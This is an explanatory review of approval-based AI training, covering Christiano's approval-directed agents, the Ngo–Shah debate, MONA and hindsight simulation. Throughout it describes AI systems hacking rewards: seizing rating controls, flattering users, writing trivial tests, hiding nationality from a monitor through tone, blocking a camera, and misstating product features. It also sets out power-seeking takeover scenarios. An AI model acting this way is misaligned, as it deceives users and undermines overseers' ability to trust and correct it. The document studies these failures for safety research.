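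Suppose the AI has an action worth 0.6 and could find one worth 0.9 if it got an answer to a question. If asking has a 70% chance of getting an answer, a 20% chance of getting none and a 10% chance of causing harm (worth 0), it is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.75. That is more than 0.6, so the AI should ask. If the chances are 50%, 20% and 30%, asking is worth only 0.57, so the AI should act on what it already knows. In practice the AI doesn't know these chances. Kosoy posed the open problem of finding realistic assumptions under which an AI could do nearly as well as possible, judged by the user's own beliefs, while asking few questions.

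Kosoy also proposed a bound on how much damage such an AI could do. Suppose either this AI or a safe baseline policy runs until some future event, such as the arrival of a better AI, and the best possible policy takes over afterwards. The AI is dangerous to the extent that the user's expected utility is higher with the baseline. Because this comparison includes what happens after the event, the AI can't count as safe by doing well before the event and ruining later opportunities.

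To stay within this bound, the AI would predict the user's answers to randomly chosen questions and check its predictions. It would depart from the baseline only when this evidence shows that an action is safe. An AI that can't predict its user well would then be unhelpful but not harmful. Kosoy acknowledges a serious difficulty, which is that the AI can check that a user says "yes" but not that the user would still say it after hearing every possible objection.

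### What has been tried on large models

Hardly any of this has been tried on large models. There seem to be no published tests in which a large model builds a utility set from people's answers and chooses by minimax regret, and no tests of infrafunctions or dialogic reinforcement learning. *Quantilization*, an online reference entry last edited in 2024, describes quantilisers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

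The closest experiments use best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N responses and a scoring model picks the one it scores highest. The model's usual behaviour is the reference distribution, and no response becomes more than N times as likely as before, so a larger N has much the same effect as a smaller q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how true quality can start to fall as this selection gets stronger, even while the scores keep rising. One remedy is soft best-of-N, which uses the Boltzmann rule to pick a response at random while favouring high scores.

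*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft selection to models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. This fits the example with ten actions, where drawing from too many lost most of the benefit.

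*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) comes closer to the idea of lowering the bound at a boundary. It subtracts a penalty from a response's score if the response is unusual for the model, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. If the penalty is large enough for unusual responses and small for typical ones, the reduced score is a lower bound on true quality, and a close one for good responses. The model can then pick the response with the highest lower bound instead of choosing at random. But the penalty also lowers the scores of unusual responses that are exceptionally good.

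## Does asking for approval of single actions ask less of people?

Bound queries let people be imprecise about what a plan is worth, but someone still has to judge the whole plan or its outcomes. With approval feedback, the evaluator judges only the next action. The evaluator no longer has to predict what a reward maximiser would do with a set of numbers, which people do badly, but still has to predict the action's consequences. Researchers disagree about whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, and their disagreement depends largely on a claim about people for which there is only indirect evidence.

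### Choosing the action with the best predicted rating

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an evaluator would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The evaluator only has to rate some actions, because the agent learns from those ratings to predict the others.

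Such an AI may have to think far ahead. For example, knowing that the client might leave helps it predict how the user would rate a blunt email. But it doesn't choose actions to get better ratings later.

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 achieves only part of this. An AI trained that way has no reason to influence later ratings, but it can still gain by influencing the rating of its current action. Suppose that flattering the user makes the user raise every rating by 0.2, and that in any mood the user rates flattery 0.1 lower than asking first. An AI that maximises the rating it receives will choose flattery, because it gains 0.2 and loses only 0.1. Christiano's AI compares the ratings of both actions in the same mood, so it asks first. To learn those ratings, it needs the user to rate some actions that the AI didn't take.

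Christiano acknowledged a loophole in which the AI's expectation about who will control the ratings is self-fulfilling. If the AI expects to seize the rating controls and give that action full marks, seizing them has the highest predicted rating, so the AI does it. If it expects the evaluator to stay in charge, seizing the controls has a low predicted rating, so the AI leaves them alone.

The size of the ratings can matter too. Christiano describes an AI deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The AI thinks that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the evaluator knows whether it will. If the evaluator gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI crosses. If the evaluator gives 1 for crossing a safe bridge, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for crossing a bridge that collapses, crossing still has an expected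 rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.999, so the AI takes the detour. Ranking the actions correctly is therefore enough only when the AI can tell which ranking applies. Otherwise the evaluator must also decide how much worse a crash is than a detour, as the designer of a reward function must.

Christiano argued that errors in approval do less harm than errors in a goal. An apathetic evaluator who rates actions superficially would get a half-hearted AI, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal might work against its user. That is plausible for some mistakes, but superficial ratings can also favour bad work that looks good. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people with three minutes to check each answer approved many wrong ones.

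A powerful enough search would also find actions whose descriptions mislead the evaluator. Christiano answers that the evaluator should be more capable than the process that proposes the actions. In his training scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, a person judges with help from copies of the current AI. Developers train a new AI on the results, and copies of that AI help with the next round. In each round, the evaluator therefore only has to be slightly more capable than the AI, and it never has to judge the whole future at once.

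### Bringing the evaluator into the decision

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares two problems, one of which is manipulation of the evaluator. An AI that maximises the reward it expects to receive has an incentive to interfere with whatever supplies the reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The remedy is to have the AI judge its plans by its current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function then scores badly, because the current function assigns no value to the inflated scores that would follow.

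The hard problem arises when the utility function measures how much a person likes the results. Rewriting the function still scores badly, but manipulating the person can score well. Approval direction applies the same remedy once more, with the present evaluator's judgement deciding what the AI does. Made-up scores out of 10 for three plans show the difference:

| What the AI maximises | Do the job properly | Rewrite the scoring program | Trick the user into being pleased |
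| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score it will receive | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| The user's future satisfaction | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| The present user's approval of the action | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A tricked user would be pleased later, but a user who hears about the trick in advance objects to it now.

The trick gets a zero only if the user understands the plan. If the user sees only "send a progress report" and not that the report is false, the trick could get a 7 too. Nobody could check every plan that an AI considers, so a learned model of the user would have to make most of these judgements. Demski leaves open how to trust that model and how an AI limited in this way could compete with one that plans freely.

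### Ngo's equivalence argument

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued that approval training has no clear safety benefit and makes training much harder. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research at the time, defended approval training.

Ngo starts with an evaluator who knows the true rewards and can predict perfectly. The ideal approval score for an action is then its Q-value under the best possible policy, Q\*. An AI trained on those scores with γ = 0 takes the same actions as one that maximises the sum of the true rewards.

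The argument also works in reverse. Let M(s, a) be any approval score for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Define a reward by

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The optimal Q-values for any reward satisfy

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

If we put M in place of Q\*, the two terms with γ cancel and the equation holds. When γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so M is the optimal Q-function for this reward. Every approval score therefore has a matching reward with the same best policy.

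The email example shows how the conversion works. The ratings are out of 10, and there is no discounting because the task is short.

| Situation | Action | Approval | Matching reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft ready | Send now | 3 | 3 |
| Draft ready | Ask first | 8 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| User has agreed | Send | 9 | 9 |
| User has agreed | Delete the draft | 1 | 1 |

Sending now earns 3, while asking and then sending earns −1 + 9 = 8, so the totals match the original ratings. The conversion also prevents positive cycles. If the user rates asking a second time at 5, an AI that added up the ratings could gain by asking forever. After the conversion, the reward for asking again is 5 − 9 = −4, so the AI sends the email.

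Shah accepted the equivalence, at least where the AI has few actions to choose from. The conversion requires finding the highest rating available in the next state, and for an assistant that can write any email, that means finding the highest-rated of all possible emails. Shah also questioned the point of converting, because the evaluator has already worked out which action deserves the credit and the conversion makes the AI work it out again.

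Ngo noted that the equivalence fails if the AI can influence its own feedback. An AI that maximises a sum of rewards and finds a way to raise all later ratings has a reason to get into a position to use it, but an AI that maximises only the current rating doesn't. Ngo doubted this would matter much, because he thought an AI was unlikely to discover such tampering by accident during training.

They agreed that approval training doesn't necessarily produce an AI that thinks only about the present. An AI trained to predict Q-values may learn to plan, because planning helps it predict them. If approval is safer, it must be because of which actions people approve.

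### Would approval teach an AI to seek power?

An AI that wants to collect berries can collect more if it has more land and nobody switches it off. Researchers call aims like these, which help achieve many different final goals, convergent instrumental goals.

Shah argued that most simple rewards lead to these goals, but that approval almost never does unless the evaluator thinks pursuing them is right. Ngo replied that if the evaluator approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries, and predicts correctly, the AI will learn to acquire land and avoid being switched off under approval too. Shah answered that an evaluator who saw the AI trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. But as Ngo pointed out, a reward function can also penalise taking power without permission. A person who can notice the AI doing this when giving approval can also notice it when giving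 rewards.

Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, suggested another difference. Rewarding a powerful AI when Turner has a fun day could lead it to take over the world to guarantee it. If the AI instead needed approval for each action, Turner would have to approve every step of the takeover, so many separate judgements would have to go wrong together. Ngo denied that the judgements were separate, because the evaluator judges each step by the same expectation about where it leads.

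Turner's argument offers less protection the more closely the evaluator's mistakes are connected. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps and the evaluator has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of approving all ten is one in 10²⁰. If a single false belief makes every step look harmless, as happens when the evaluator has misunderstood the whole plan, the chance is still 1%.

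The equivalence doesn't settle this dispute. One participant pointed out that an AI that follows randomly chosen scores for its actions is also optimal for some reward function, yet is unlikely to seek power. A matching reward may therefore exist without resembling the simple rewards that people write.

The claim that simple rewards invite power-seeking has limits. Turner cited results in which optimal policies tend to seek power when rewards are random and the AI meets certain conditions. This tendency grows as γ approaches 1. But people don't choose rewards at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the general claim, but says the claim may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute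 power.

### Can the evaluator avoid manipulation by judging early?

Ngo's other example was an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. The evaluator rates each paragraph before seeing the next, so the AI can't get a good rating by writing a manipulative book. But to judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the evaluator has to predict the rest. If the AI plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI, a detailed enough prediction will include that propaganda, which may persuade the evaluator.

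A vaguer prediction might be safe, but Ngo thought it would be useless for difficult work. To approve a particular bolt for a rocket, an evaluator must know how the bolt will fit parts the AI hasn't designed yet. Ngo expected engineering to need at least as much detail as persuasion does.

This is a good objection to relying on an evaluator who simulates everything the AI will do, but many useful judgements need much less prediction. A user can reject a false progress report without predicting how convincing it will be, and an engineer can insist on standard bolts without picturing the finished rocket. The objection is stronger for original work, where nobody has rules like these.

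Evan Hubinger described an exception, an AI trained only to imitate the evaluator. The evaluator produces their own answer, and training rewards the AI for matching it closely. Nobody predicts the consequences of the AI's answer, so the AI can't gain by making those consequences look attractive. Ngo accepted the point but doubted that imitation would produce AI as capable as other methods.

Demski, who also took part, concluded that the label "approval" means little by itself. If an AI that collects berries is trained on a person's approval of each action, it gets no credit for building something that will later fool the person. But developers could take an AI that maximises future rewards, use its Q-values as "approval", and train a second AI on them with γ = 0. The second AI would learn the same tricks as the first, so any benefit has to come from the person who judges the actions.

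### Do people make safer mistakes with approval?

Shah's main claim was that small mistakes in approval are unlikely to give an AI a reason to do something catastrophic, while small mistakes in rewards can. This isn't true of every small mistake. If each reward is wrong by at most ε, the policy that looks best loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

compared with the truly best one. If each approval score is within ε of the ideal Q-value, the greatest possible loss is exactly the same. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 20 points in both cases.

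In the example of the halfway state, worth −1 on the way to a goal worth 20, staying there loses about 1.2 points per step compared with carrying on. An error larger than that traps the AI, whether a designer overstates the reward for the halfway state or an evaluator overrates staying there.

Shah's claim is better understood as a claim about which mistakes people make. A designer can assign +1 to the halfway state because it leads to the goal, without picturing an AI that stands still there. To make the same mistake, an evaluator would have to see the AI standing still and approve of it. In Shah's example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, and nobody watching would have approved of another lap of the circle.

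But nobody watching would have kept giving it points either, as Shah partly conceded. He replied that people are still better at giving approval than rewards, and cited the COACH paper by MacGlashan and colleagues. In its experiment, people's scores for the same step depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. That is evidence against treating the scores as rewards, but it doesn't show that they would be reliable as approval. If people praise a detour early in training and barely react to the best route later, an AI that pools all the scores may prefer the detour. Approval works only if people rank actions consistently, so developers may have to discard old ratings or ask people to rate several actions at once.

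The dog experiments by Ho and colleagues are better evidence for Shah's view, because people could teach the whole task only to learners that didn't try to maximise the total score people gave them. But some people rewarded steps that led away from the house, which would also mislead an AI trained on approval. In all these experiments, the person could see the whole grid and already knew the best route.

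Ngo made the same objection to the evidence from COACH. It is natural to nudge a learner towards behaviour we already have in mind, but we want advanced AI to find strategies we don't know. In Go, a simple program can check who won, so AlphaGo's developers could use that result as its reward. Rating each of its moves would have required someone to understand them first, which Ngo thought would have delayed the system by years or decades.

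Shah answered that the evaluator should be stronger than the AI, through iterated amplification or through debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. An AI could then propose moves that the evaluator hadn't thought of but could recognise as good. Shah and Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, because people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and Shah doubted that they reach that judgement by comparing outcomes. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes.

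They may both be right, for different decisions. Rules of thumb are reliable for familiar choices, such as whether to lie to a client, and people can apply them without forecasting the consequences. They are little help in choosing which of two new drug designs to test. The evidence so far supports Shah's claim for familiar conduct but leaves it open for new strategies, because no experiment in the debate compares people who give rewards with people who give approval on a long task where neither group knows the best action.

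### What the evaluator gives up

An evaluator who gives rewards can wait to see an action's results before judging it. For example, when the assistant sends a blunt email, the user can enter 0, see how the client replies, and then give +1 or −10. The AI attributes the later reward to the email. With approval, the user has to judge the email when it is sent, before seeing the client's reply.

A compromise is to record the whole course of events and rate each action afterwards. Evaluators need less foresight this way, but a misleading result can improve the ratings of all the actions that produced it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested approval from evaluators who judge without waiting for the outcome (see the next section).

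Nobody can wait a century to give feedback on a very long plan, so someone has to predict its effects either way, as Shah pointed out and Ngo agreed. Approval therefore adds the most difficulty for effects that appear within minutes or months, when people could have based a reward on the real result.

Approval also makes the AI depend on the evaluator's forecasts. If the risk of losing the client is really 4%, sending the email is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.5. A user who thinks the risk is 10% values sending at 0, so the AI asks and loses 0.1 per email. If the risk is really 30% and the user thinks it is 2%, the user approves of sending, and the AI loses 2.5 per email compared with asking. These losses occur even if the AI knows the true risk, and in these examples the loss is much larger when the user underestimates the risk.

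Christiano says that performance is limited by whichever is less able, the AI or its evaluator. A chess program that optimizes for approval plays moves that its evaluator thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can agree and see what happens, or refuse and permanently rule out much of what the AI could do.

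They might also approve because the AI has been right before. Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) suggests a related rule, in which the AI takes the action that scores highest on

E_H[U_H | the AI takes action a when it knows e]

Here U_H is the person's utility function, E_H is an average that uses the person's own beliefs, and e is the AI's information. Demski distinguishes this method from approval direction because the AI uses the person's beliefs and utilities, not their ratings. This method prevents an AI from carrying out a plan that it thinks is good for people but that they think would be terrible.

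One critic objected that an AI which knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would disapprove. Demski replied that the owner would want it to buy the ticket only if they had reason to trust its beliefs about lottery tickets. An evaluator could use the same reasoning to approve an action they don't understand, wherever the AI has a record that people can check. But a good record in one area doesn't show that the AI is reliable in another, such as from lottery tickets to accelerators.

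### Byrnes's version: approving of conduct

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn the way brains do, defended approval-directed agents in 2026. He doesn't think Christiano's training scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, can produce very powerful AI. But he thinks people sometimes behave like approval-directed agents, so the idea can work in an intelligent mind.

In his example, Alex is proud of being honest and admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. If Alex only wanted as much approval as possible, the trick would be worthwhile. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, Alex imagines how Hugh would react to it and no longer finds it attractive. The imagined Hugh judges the plan in the present, like the evaluator in Demski's remedy.

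Byrnes suggests that an inborn reward in the brain, which he calls Approval Reward, produces this feeling. This is a hypothesis, and honest behaviour has other possible explanations. One commenter suggests that Alex may be honest to protect a long relationship, because Hugh would turn against Alex after discovering the trick. In reply to a similar worry, Byrnes says that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it.

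This version can require much less of the evaluator, because Hugh doesn't have to understand Alex's work. For example, someone can do research in string theory while imagining the approval of a religious figure or a cartoon character who judges only whether the researcher is honest. The motivation and skill come from the researcher's own curiosity and knowledge of physics. An AI built this way would also need some other source of goals and skill, and approval would restrain how it pursued those goals. People would still have to say what counts as honest in unfamiliar cases, but they wouldn't have to rate every equation.

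Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to solve either of the problems Demski raised. The AI's imagined evaluator could come to differ from the real one. And if the AI proposes a plan that relies on a branch of physics nobody has invented yet, an imitation of today's evaluator won't be able to evaluate the plan.

A critic argued that when people imagine approval from someone who can't answer back, nothing corrects their mistakes. Real approval, the critic added, may draw the most capable people into fields such as mathematics, where others can check their work, and away from philosophy and long-term strategy. The critic also suggested that some people may do good partly because their abilities are limited, and that a developer could remove that limit from an AI. Byrnes replied that he wasn't proposing to copy people. He argued that if even a few people sometimes act this way, then a brain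 can do it, and finding out how might help someone design an AI that does too.

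## Should people judge an action before or after its consequences appear?

A person who approves an action in advance has to forecast its effects, and people often forecast badly. If the person waits to see the effects, the AI can gain by influencing what the person sees. Two research groups published tests of opposite remedies in January 2025. One group's method, MONA, trains an AI on judgements that don't depend on how an action turned out, while the other's, RLHS, shows evaluators simulated consequences before they judge.

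Both methods target reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward for behaviour its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA at Google DeepMind, distinguish single-step from multi-step hacks. A single-step hack is one bad action that earns a high reward, such as an answer that flatters the user. A multi-step hack involves at least two actions that earn a high reward only in combination, such as blocking a camera and then doing what the camera was meant to prevent.

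### How MONA removes the reason to prepare an exploit

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the AI takes the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an evaluator's forecast of how much the action will help later. The AI doesn't add any later rewards, so γ is 0. For sending the blunt email, r_I is +1 and a correct forecast is −3. The sum is still the Q-value, −2, but the part about the future now comes from the evaluator.

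Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Very easy tests get no extra reward at the first step, but they make the second step easier. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the second step's reward back to the first, so the AI learns to write easy tests. MONA doesn't, so the AI learns to write them only if the evaluator rates them at least as highly as good tests. The evaluator doesn't have to recognise the exploit, because being puzzled by a strange action is enough to make them rate it lower.

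Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a diagram of causes and effects. An AI has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the total that the AI maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the AI an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this incentive to the current state, reward and approval.

If the evaluator correctly forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, the AI provably does at least as well as the expert.

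### Three tests without human evaluators

In the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. Writing worthless tests instead of perfect ones lowered the reward by 0.1, while passing all the tests instead of none raised it by 1. Given a sorting problem after about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. In ten training runs per method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

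In the second test, the model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

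The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, although it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model did much worse. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The monitor probably didn't cause the ordinarily trained model to hide nationality, because that model also hid it in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

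The third test used a simple agent on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that Google DeepMind released. With ordinary training, the agent used this exploit 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

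No people gave feedback in these tests. A language model supplied the ratings in the first two, and the researchers calculated the approval in the third from a policy that already did the task properly. The results are good evidence that MONA changes what an AI learns from a given set of ratings, but they don't show whether people can supply good enough ratings.

### How good does the approval have to be?

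Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts in the box-pushing task and varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps of reward it added up, from one to 50. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. If the horizon was too long, it learned that blocking the camera increased its reward. Some horizons in between still produced the intended behaviour, but the range narrowed as the noise grew. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to finish the task, though it blocked the camera less than with very noisy approval.

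David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Daniel Filan in a June 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that random noise is fairly harmless, because it is unlikely to favour the exact steps an exploit needs. A consistent bias could be worse. For instance, an evaluator who always prefers tidy records might reward an agent for deleting evidence of its mistakes.

How evaluators make their forecasts also matters. In another version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The AI still looked only one step ahead, but basing approval on results brought the exploit back. The AI learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

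Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the evaluator decides on a rating | Main drawback |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts whether the action would help the evaluator finish the task personally | The AI learns only plans that the evaluator could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | Good plans that the evaluator doesn't understand get low ratings |
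| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulator and looks at the result | The AI may nudge the evaluator into completing an exploit |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulator | The AI can learn any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

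Heath replaced the calculated approval in the box-pushing task with a learned model. With the best version, the agent never used the exploit but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have learned enough to do either. Heath defined approval as the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of the exploit, so someone must already know what the exploit looks like to train the model. MONA is supposed to work without that knowledge.

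### Where short-sighted training falls short

Single-step hacks remain possible. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers penalised long programs to prevent this. Lindner argued that such tricks are easier to catch because the AI has fewer ways to deceive people in one step than in ten.

Lindner also acknowledged that the model scoring the tests seemed to give thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. If it had scored easy and thorough tests equally, MONA would not have trained the AI towards either, and the result would have depended on the AI's existing habits. The loan test had a similar weakness. A summary might accidentally hint at nationality, and the second step rewards the AI for detecting the hint. Lindner thought stronger training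 might have taught the AI to detect such hints.

Filan worried most about evaluators with moderate knowledge. An evaluator who can't see that an action prepares an exploit won't reward it, and one who understands the exploit will reject it. But someone who correctly predicts that a strange corporate structure will make a large profit, without seeing that the profit comes from fraud, will approve it. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with prediction markets, but thought few evaluators would be in this position.

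There is no general guarantee that a shorter horizon prevents exploits, because an AI can also choose the first step of one by luck. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two paths that have three rewards each:

| Rewards the AI counts | Path A: +1, −10, +100 | Path B: −1, +10, −100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First only | +1 | −1 |
| First two | −9 | +9 |
| All three | +91 | −91 |

An AI that counts only one reward picks the same path as an AI that counts all three, while an AI that counts two picks the other path. If the 100 points came from an exploit, the most short-sighted AI would reach it without searching for it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an AI that searches for exploits. That seems right, since few exploits happen to begin with an attractive first step.

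Like other approval training, MONA can miss excellent strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake. Filan, who follows computer Go, replied that the opponent and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's forecasts to see how far the program could surpass the amateur. The experiment would be useful because a Go program's real strength is easy to measure.

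Developers also have to choose how much an AI does between ratings. Lindner suggested making each step as long as possible without letting the AI do catastrophic or irreversible harm within it, such as an hour of research instead of a day. Lindner also regretted that the team hadn't managed a realistic demonstration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, lists MONA as one way to limit how hard an AI pursues its reward, and warns that a very capable AI could still exploit the approval.

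### Showing evaluators what happened next

Chatbot developers usually train on one response at a time, so Lindner considers ordinary RLHF already much like MONA. A chatbot can still give bad advice that sounds good, a problem that *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses. The paper points out that advice helps or harms people through the decisions they make afterwards, but users usually rate it before they learn how those decisions turned out.

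RLHS, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A world model, which is an AI that predicts consequences, simulates the result.
3. The evaluator sees the result and judges the conversation.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgements.

Without step 2, the evaluator reports a foresight value, which is the expected utility given what the user believes after the conversation. The chatbot can raise this value by making the user too optimistic. The hindsight value instead uses the world model's prediction of how good a purchase will be. The conversation isn't an input to that prediction, so the chatbot can't raise it by exaggerating.

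In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The listing for a third set, at $1,010, doesn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

Liang and colleagues gave a customer a utility of −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying the $1,438 set therefore gave a utility of 1, and buying the $1,860 set gave 0.77. In simulated shopping, one chatbot trained on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility was −0.71. Hindsight training raised the average utility to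 0.18. Results were similar in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

### What real shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to make imaginary purchases in ten scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose questions from a short menu and read answers the chatbot had generated in advance. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

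| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

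Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer, simulated the results and gave the feedback used to train these chatbots. People then tested the trained chatbots. As a check on the model's feedback, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten. That result is encouraging but would still be plausible if the true rate of agreement were about 75%. There seem to be no independent replications of RLHS or published reports of its use in a commercial chatbot.

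Other work supports the worry about immediate ratings. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and users' well-being, argues that comparing responses within a single session rewards agreement and reassurance, even when the user needs to hear something uncomfortable. In live tests described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a company's users gave more positive feedback to a model trained on such feedback, but the training also gave the model new ways to game that feedback.

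### What the simulator has to get right

The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with the much smaller model they were training as the chatbot, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the right answer in the shop depended on a short list of product features, and the results of most advice are harder to predict.

A simulator that the assistant can't influence can still be wrong. If the simulator badly underestimates the risk that a blunt email will lose the client, the assistant learns to send it, just as it would if the user made that mistake. If the simulator reads the assistant's account of the plan, the assistant can also gain by misleading the simulator.

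The simulation must run for long enough too. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the difference in value between two options can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, 50 steps bring the limit down to about 0.05. At γ = 0.99, the same 50 steps leave a possible error of about 60, out of a maximum total of 100. Hindsight therefore helps much less when the important effects come late.

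Evaluators also learn nothing about the options they didn't choose. In another example, dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had the adjustable racks that a customer wanted, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have found that it had the racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. The purchase had a utility of 770/950 = 0.81, far better than −1 for a dishwasher without the racks, but the training gave the chatbot little incentive to mention the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues also tested showing evaluators the full information, which removes this gap but is rarely possible outside a simulation.

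### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses flattery, a single-step hack, but argue that feedback based on results encourages multi-step hacks, as in their loan test. For future AI that is much more capable than people, they would rather keep feedback based on foresight and reduce single-step hacks by giving evaluators better help. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, so the two groups disagree more about how to handle very capable agents than about today's chatbots.

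The choice depends on whether people's forecasts or the visible results are more misleading. Suppose the assistant can hide a share h of the clients it loses, perhaps by filing their complaints where the user never looks. If 30% of blunt emails lose a client, the average result that the user sees from sending is

1 − 10 × 0.3 × (1 − h)

This exceeds the 0.5 for asking only if the assistant hides more than five-sixths of the losses. A user who judges in advance makes the same mistake only if they estimate the risk at below 5%. If the true risk is 8%, hiding 38% of the losses is enough to mislead the user who waits, but the user who judges in advance is still misled only if their estimate is below 5%.

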